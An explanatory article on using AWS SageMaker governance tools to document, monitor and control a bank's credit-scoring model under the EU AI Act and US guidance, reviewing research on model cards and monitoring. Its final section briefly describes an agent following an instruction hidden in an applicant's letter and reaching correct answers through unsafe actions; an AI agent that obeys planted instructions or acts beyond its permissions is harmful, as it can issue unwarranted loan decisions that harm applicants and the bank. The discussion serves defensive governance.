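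Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, overrule it, and stop it. The card can describe the limits, the dashboard can alert engineers to unusual data, and the deployment engineer can stop the model by deleting its endpoint. However, the person who notices that an applicant's score makes no sense is likely to be a loan officer who has never opened SageMaker. The bank has to give that officer a way to overrule the score and a manual procedure for when the model is switched off.

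Article 72 requires the bank to actively collect data on the system's performance and check that the system still complies with the law. Model Monitor would supply much of that data, at least for existing customers. The bank also needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which would leave only three months before the December date. Banks may instead build the necessary elements into monitoring plans they already have under financial law.

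Model Dashboard is also fairly close to the model inventory in the US guidance, but it covers only the models in an AWS account. The bank would have to add a fraud model bought from another company and run elsewhere. The agencies also recommend looking at risks that several models share. Suppose the credit model and two others use the same file of incomes. A mistake in that file could affect all three, but the dashboard would list them as separate entries, and somebody would have to notice the connection.

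Role Manager matters less for these requirements, because neither Annex IV nor the US guidance prescribes which permissions a data scientist should have. Role Manager's policies could form part of the description of cybersecurity measures under point 2(h). The new Article 4a sets a stricter rule for bias testing. If the bank needs applicants' ethnic origin to test whether its model discriminates, it may use it only exceptionally, and only when other data would not be enough. It must limit access to authorised people, document that access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An administrator could put the data in a separate storage bucket and use Role Manager to specify who may read it, but would also have to restrict the compute role in the same way.

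### Who has to comply

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces this definition. The bank built its credit model and uses it under its own name, so it is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. AWS only supplies the platform in this example, but it would be the provider if it sold its own finished credit-scoring system.

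AWS may still have some duties as a supplier. The Act requires a company that supplies tools or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give. Under the Digital Omnibus, companies can be fined for breaking this rule. But this doesn't transfer the bank's duties to AWS. For instance, when AWS stopped offering Model Monitor to new customers, they still had to meet any duty they had to monitor.

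If the bank bought the model instead, the seller would normally be the provider, but the bank would still be responsible for how it used the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it would have to appoint competent overseers, tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and suspend use and alert the authorities if it found a serious risk. An adviser on preparing for the Act wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many deployers wrongly think these duties are "the vendor's job". The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies also expect a bank to have the models it buys validated, even when the seller keeps the code secret.

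Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Banks keep them as part of their records under financial law, so they may well have to keep them longer. The bank needs the credit model's logs for longer anyway, because it can't fully check the model's predictions until a year after it makes the loans.

### Whether a complete record is enough

There is a good case for a standard record. Even if gathering the facts about a model rarely takes the months that Amazon mentioned, recording them during the work is easier than reconstructing them later. An inspector reading fifty cards can find the intended uses in the same place each time. Under the amended Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation in machine-readable form, which a bank can supply more easily if its records already have a fixed structure.

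One disadvantage of standard forms is that providers can't easily adapt them to their own organisation, which is partly why the EU dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The fixed structure of SageMaker's card has the same drawback.

The more serious objection is that a complete record can describe a bad model. Suppose the bank tests its credit model on 10,000 past loans, 800 of which defaulted, and the model predicts that every borrower will repay. It is right about the other 9,200 loans, so the data scientist can truthfully enter an accuracy of 92%. The card may be complete and correct, but the model identified none of the 800 defaults and is useless for deciding whom to lend to.

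The usual answer is independent validation. A validator who knows the subject and did not build the model would ask how many of the defaulters it identified. Point 4 of Annex IV helps because it requires the bank to explain why its metrics are appropriate, and the bank would struggle to defend accuracy alone. The validator also needs the authority to stop the model from going into use, which is why the US agencies include standing in the organisation in their definition of effective challenge.

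SageMaker can support this process, but the bank has to set most of it up. Role Manager has no ready-made persona for a validator, so an administrator would have to create one with permission to read the test data and run new tests. The bank should also prevent data scientists from approving their own cards, and block deployment until somebody else has approved the card. Even then, a risk officer could approve a card without reviewing it properly, so a signed validation report kept with the card would be better evidence of a proper review.

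In both the EU and the United States, a bank could legally start lending with the 92% model before anyone outside the bank had looked at it. Among Annex III systems, the EU currently uses outside assessment bodies only for biometric ones, so the bank would assess its own credit model, though authorities could examine it later. US agencies recommend independent challenge, but in guidance that they have said they will not enforce.

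## Is there evidence that such tools make models more accountable?

There is little direct evidence on the SageMaker tools, and it comes from AWS and a customer that Amazon chose. There is more research on similar tools, which covers what people write in model cards and what goes wrong with alerts fairly well, but covers much less about whether anyone has to answer for a bad model. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines accountability as facing "consequential judgement" for a system's behaviour and effects, and by that standard a complete record is useful only if somebody acts on it.

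### Evidence on the SageMaker tools

The customer is Capitec, a South African bank that had more than ten million digital clients at the time. Its engineers run a central platform on SageMaker for data scientists in several product lines. In Amazon's press release, the engineer Dean Matter said that Model Cards kept facts about the models in one place, Model Dashboard showed how each model performed, and Role Manager simplified access for the product lines.

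This testimonial shows that a large bank recognised the problem and was willing to recommend the tools publicly. But Amazon published it on launch day, so Capitec can hardly have used the finished products for long. Matter didn't describe any case in which a card or an alert led the bank to fix or withdraw a model. A soil-mapping company in the same press release said it had cut the time from research to deployment to a month, but this was with the geospatial tools. Even a figure from Capitec would be weak evidence, since Amazon would be unlikely to publish an unfavourable one.

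It isn't clear whether anyone outside AWS has measured the effects of the three tools. Nigenda and colleagues, most of them at AWS, tested Model Monitor, which supplies the dashboard's alerts. One test used a public dataset in which the share of favourable outcomes differed between two groups by about 20 percentage points. They set various limits on the acceptable gap and checked whether the software raised an alarm when it should. With about 2,000 records it was almost always right, and with about 200 it was right around 80% of the time. If the credit bank scores 200 applicants a day, it could expect a reliable warning of a gap that size in about ten days.

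They also simulated a model that drifted over time. Retraining it only when its error passed a threshold gave better results than a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. These are useful technical results, but the simulated model had only one input, and the simulation didn't include staff who might ignore an alert. The paper also describes a lender that made applicants' age optional. Model Monitor detected the change and alerted the people responsible, but the paper doesn't name the lender or say what those people did next.

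### What people write in model cards

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covers the period just before AWS launched its tools. It examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to check which parts of the cards developers had filled in. The last column of the table shows who fills in the nearest equivalent on a SageMaker card.

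| Part of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded models | On a SageMaker card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% | Mostly SageMaker |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% | A person |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% | SageMaker, if somebody supplies a report |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% | No dedicated field |

Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections that developers had filled in included results, so perhaps one card in 25 had performance results in that section. These were usually averages over the whole test set, with no breakdown by group.

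Automation helped where it was available. Software wrote 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact, using standard text. But SageMaker mostly automates the part of the card about training, which developers already tended to complete, so the bank's cards could easily show the same imbalance unless somebody checks them.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 model documents by hand and found similar gaps. Only 32% explained when not to use the model, and fewer than 10% backed their statements about ethics with concrete measurements. Hugging Face had promoted model cards with guides and training materials, but its cards were on average no more informative than ordinary documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub.

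The same researchers then tested whether prompting helps. They gave 16 people with data science experience a model card with three planted inconsistencies. Eight used DocML, a tool that shows the standard headings, explains each one and warns about empty sections. Three of those eight added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race, while nobody in the other group did. But the DocML users corrected only 9 of their 24 inconsistencies, and the others corrected 10. The study was small and allowed about 20 minutes for each task, but it is a plausible guide to Model Cards, whose questionnaire is also a set of prompts. Prompts can remind the bank's data scientist to write about self-employed borrowers, but they probably won't reveal that the card describes the wrong training file.

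Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of better cards. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16 models, with no significant change in the control group. The first batch of 26 did no better than its controls, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. But downloads are a poor measure of accountability, because a card that discloses a model's flaws should sometimes discourage people from using it.

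Newer studies suggest that public cards have become more complete but still cover risk poorly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% covered the model's architecture and test metrics, roughly 60% covered unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability (how people can make sense of what the model does). The 60% is well above the 32% that Bhat and colleagues found, but the samples differ too much to establish a trend.

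*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available. In January 2026, 498 of them had a card and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. But the safety sections often contained only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of how anyone had tested it. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance information its card contained. The developer's identity predicted this better, which suggests that the bank's own habits and rules will matter more than AWS's template.

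All of these cards are public, and most of their writers could leave a section empty without consequences. A bank's internal cards might be better, because a risk officer can refuse to approve a model until somebody describes its limits. They might also be worse, because no outsider reads them and a data scientist who wants approval has a reason to play down a weakness. The 28 company cards that Bhat and colleagues read are a closer comparison. They did best on half of the 22 questions, but companies wrote those for the public too.

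The best test of whether model cards improve accountability is their use in an organization's internal decisions. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes one such case at Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, where cards help a governance team decide who may use which AI model. The team hoped that working with the cards would also teach people to evaluate models, but it had not yet tested this.

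### Tools for auditors

Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 practitioners, mostly in North America. More than 180 of the tools help people set standards or document systems, a category that includes model cards, and about 120 measure performance. Only two help auditors communicate their results, and fewer than 15 help people press for change afterwards.

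Model Cards and Model Dashboard therefore belong to the two kinds of tool that were already most common. A count of tools doesn't measure their effect, and the researchers recruited the practitioners largely through their own contacts. Still, the interviews help explain why more documentation may not lead to more accountability. Auditors often couldn't get the data they needed, and one said that companies usually let in people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. The credit bank could use Role Manager to give an outside auditor permission to read its test data, but the bank would still decide whether to allow the audit.

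### What happens after an alert

Research on monitoring applies more directly to SageMaker, because it mostly concerns staff who look after their own organisation's models. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). Many said the true outcomes arrived late, in one case always by at least two weeks. The delay is a year for the credit bank. Simple checks missed some errors, and statistical comparisons with past data raised too many false alarms. None of the engineers said their company had found the right setting.

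*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), which appears to draw on the same interviews, reports that engineers then got tired of false alarms and silenced the alerts, at the risk of missing a real fall in performance. Model Monitor relies on similar rules and statistical tests, so the bank's engineers could do the same. Nobody would then be watching the model, even though the bank officially had a monitoring system.

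The problem persisted in 2025. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom monitored their models. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week. Among the roughly 30 people who described their difficulties with monitoring, the main complaints were extra work, including false alarms, and complicated setup. Unlike in the earlier interviews, few mentioned missing outcomes. This may be because many respondents worked with generative AI or in small teams, and only about a tenth of the purposes they gave for using machine learning were managing risk or detecting fraud. The survey is therefore weak evidence that missing outcomes are a minor problem for lenders.

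In the survey, about three quarters of those who monitored their models had run into problems with a live system, compared with just under half of those who didn't monitor. This is mildly encouraging, because monitoring may have revealed problems that the others missed. But people may also start monitoring because their models cause trouble, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent overview and shows most clearly how little researchers know. It reviews 94 sources, including academic papers and vendors' websites. Of the 78 that presented a tool or method, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live use. Most of the tests measured technical qualities such as accuracy and speed, and few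 measured the effect on staff or the business.

According to the review, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the setup and investigation. The two most common challenges in its sources were tracing a fault to its cause and dealing with gaps in skills or responsibility. A dashboard can help trace faults by showing how the model was built, but the bank has to decide who investigates and who may switch the model off.

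### Generative models and agents

AWS designed the 2022 tools mainly for models that make predictions and for staff who hold the permissions. Companies now also use generative models, which produce text or other content, and agents, which are generative models that use other software to carry out a series of steps. If the credit bank added an agent that reads applicants' letters, looks up their accounts and drafts a decision, it would also have to govern that agent, which acts under its own permissions.

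The bank still needs a record, but with different contents. Chae and colleagues want cards to list which other models were used to train a model, because users otherwise can't tell where its behaviour comes from. For the agent, the bank should also record its instructions, the software it can use and the actions it may take without asking. SageMaker can fill in little of this, especially if the bank rents the underlying model from another company.

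Monitoring has to change more. It is easy to check whether an income figure is missing, but harder to check a drafted decision, which can read well and still be wrong. Naveed and colleagues also write in a 2026 review that an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, so the bank has to check the steps as well as the result. Tools such as LangSmith record those steps, and many products use a second language model to grade the output. Other tools, such as LlamaFirewall and NeMo Guardrails, block content that breaks a rule.

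AWS's main offering for agents is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which it introduced in 2025. AgentCore can give an agent its own identity, record the agent's steps and check its requests to other software against the customer's rules.

There is even less evidence on monitoring agents than on monitoring predictive models. All of the review's material on checking whether agents carry out their tasks properly came from outside the academic literature, much of it from vendors. The monitoring company Sentry, for example, reports that more than 600 engineers at the AI company Anthropic use its product and resolve incidents 20–30% faster. This is more specific than Capitec's testimonial, but Sentry is describing its own product and gives no formal evaluation.

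Access control needs the least change to work for agents. Least privilege applies to an agent as it does to an analyst, and the bank can give either one an IAM role. The bank should let the agent read the current applicant's file and save a draft, but not open other customers' files or pay out a loan. Role Manager's templates offer little help because they describe human jobs and the machines that run training.

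The limits matter more for an agent, because it can open thousands of files in the time an analyst takes to open one. It may also follow an instruction hidden in an applicant's letter. Narrow permissions would stop the agent from paying out the loan but not from drafting an approval, which the bank has allowed it to do.
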